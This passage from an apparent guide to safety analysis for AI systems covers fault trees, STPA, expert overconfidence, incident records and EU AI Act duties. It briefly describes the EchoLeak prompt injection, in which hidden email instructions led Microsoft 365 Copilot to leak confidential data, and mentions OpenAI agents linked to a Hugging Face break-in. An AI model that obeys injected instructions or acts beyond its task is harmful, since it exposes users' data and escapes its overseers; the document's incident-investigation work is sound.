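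NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large test of fault trees on a public question. The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen (no relation to the Jens Rasmussen who described drift) led it with Saul Levine, a government official. According to NRC's short history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the work took three years and cost $3 million. Some officials hoped it would prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. The team improved the method considerably but had limited data, and the study's summary stated very low accident probabilities more confidently than the calculations justified.

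Critics attacked the numbers, and in 1977 the regulator set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. Their reasons included inadequate data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. Some errors raised the estimate, since the study gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident.

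Such overconfidence is common among experts. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, it misses 20% to 50% of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers believed, and their errors unrelated, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%. The database company's range of 0.5 to 20 deletions a year rests on a similar judgment about how wrong each input could be, so it should probably be wider.

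Lewis and colleagues also found the study "inscrutable" because its calculations were hard to follow from start to finish, which made it difficult for outsiders to check. A reader can test an AI company's analysis in the same way, by picking one number from the summary and trying to reproduce it. If that takes more than an afternoon, few other people will have checked the number.

The review concluded that no fault tree can include everything. An analyst can, however, show with reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. This is hard for a reactor, and for an AI agent that can write its own programs, it may be possible only if strict permissions limit what those programs can access.

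Even so, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience alone had established. The same doubt applies to developers who want to use a fault tree to show that an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and they have less experience to draw on.

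The study's ranking of causes proved more useful than its totals. It had identified small leaks of coolant, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important sources of risk, and its reviewers complained that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this. Six months later, in March 1979, all three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Comparisons of STPA with fault trees

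The evidence that STPA beats fault trees is weaker than the evidence from the benchmarks. Leveson and Thomas rely on workshop presentations, and Stanton's ratings cover CAST, not STPA.

Even a real difference in the number of causes would be hard to interpret. If STPA produces 60 scenarios and a fault tree 25 basic events, the analysts using STPA may have found more causes, or they may have split the same causes more finely. A fairer comparison would follow the ammonia project by having several teams use each method on the same AI system, then count how many of the next year's failures each team had listed. Until somebody does that, the better reason to choose STPA is the kind of question it leads analysts to ask.

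### Signs of a poor analysis

The most obvious sign of a weak analysis is a root cause such as "the model erred" or "human error". Either one ends the investigation before it has found something to change. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists "distributional bias" as the cause of a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities. That term is more technical, but it doesn't identify anything to change either. An investigator with the developer's records might find that the bias came from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers, which the developer could rewrite.

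A supplier or data source shared by several barriers is harder to see, because a diagram usually shows what a barrier does and not what it relies on. A reader can ask who made each barrier and where it gets its information. At the database company, three barriers in a row get their information from the label.

Every probability should come with a source, such as a log, a test with its sample size, or a named person's estimate with a date. The arithmetic also needs checking, because *Can We Trust PSA?* found that the usual calculation from minimal cut sets gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. The risk of error is greater for AI safeguards than for valves because AI safeguards often have large failure probabilities. If any one of three independent events is enough to cause an accident and each has a probability of 0.5, the probability of an accident is 0.875, but adding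 the three probabilities gives 1.5, which is impossible.

Some analyses cover only the company itself and leave out the model's supplier, the cloud provider and the regulator. This is convenient because the company doesn't have to get information from any of them, but many AI companies buy the most important part of their system from someone else. Leaving out the cloud provider was reasonable in the database company's fault tree of accidental deletions, but it would be a serious gap in an analysis of everything that could happen to the data.

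A last sign of a weak analysis is that it contains no surprises. If every cause on the diagram already has a safeguard, and every safeguard works, the analyst has probably just diagrammed the company's existing plans. A good analysis normally produces at least one unwelcome finding.

### Records for an AI investigation

Investigators often can't give a more specific explanation than "the model erred" because they don't have the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything.

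The public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. If it mistook them, the developer might need to separate emails from commands more clearly. That wouldn't help if Copilot knew they were malicious, and the model would need more training. To find out which happened, an investigator would want the email, the text that Copilot's software passed to the model, and the model's written reasoning.

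Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into three groups. System factors, such as training data, are present wherever the agent runs. Contextual factors, such as a malicious email or a broken tool, are specific to a task. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though they stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. They use the three groups to draw up a list of records, some to include in the incident report and some for developers to keep in case an investigator asks for them.

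| Kind of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts, with private details removed | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times |
| System | Exact model and system version; settings such as the random seed | Training methods, test results and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Which tools the agent had, and what they allowed it to do | What the agent tried, what came back, and the state of each tool before and after |

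The exact model version matters because investigators may need to rerun the incident, and a rerun on a newer model tests a different system. A company that rents its model should therefore find out how long the supplier keeps old versions available.

Privacy concerns and storage costs limit how long developers can keep everything. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. They recommend a similar policy, with longer storage where an agent handles money or other sensitive matters. But 30 days can be too short. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in nearly two months after staff first saw an agent using a message board, so with 30-day logs the earliest evidence would have been gone.

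Another weakness of the list is that it concentrates on the agent and its tools. An investigator could not learn from an activity log why OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, or why its decision-makers trusted the A/B test over their own testers in 2025. The investigator also needs to know who received each alert, what they did about it, who approved the launch and what information they had at the time. For the database company, that means keeping records of the reviewer's daily workload and of every change to the access rule, including who made it.

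### Standards and legal duties

International standards describe the older methods but mostly leave the choice to the analyst. IEC 61025 (second edition, 2006) covers fault tree analysis. IEC 31010 (revised in 2019) is a guide to several dozen risk assessment techniques, including fault trees, event trees and bow ties. Neither is specific to AI. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and includes guidance on safety analysis. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", can be issued faster than a full international standard. Committees revise all of these documents, so a contract that refers to one should name the edition.

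Standards like these are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. Following the code involves state-of-the-art risk modelling, though experts don't agree on what that is.

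Ezell and colleagues quote the code's third draft, which required companies to report the "chain of events" behind a serious incident and a "root cause analysis". The final code of July 2025 kept both requirements. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that summer that the EU had not said how to carry out a root cause analysis or what information to use. The phrase "chain of events" also fits a timeline or a fault tree better than a control structure, so a developer could describe the chain accurately without mentioning the missing feedback that allowed it. A developer is free to add a CAST analysis to the report.

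The database company doesn't train general-purpose models, so these duties fall on its supplier. If the agent deletes the database, the supplier may hold half the evidence and have no obligation to share it. The company should ask for logs, version histories and help with reruns before signing the contract.
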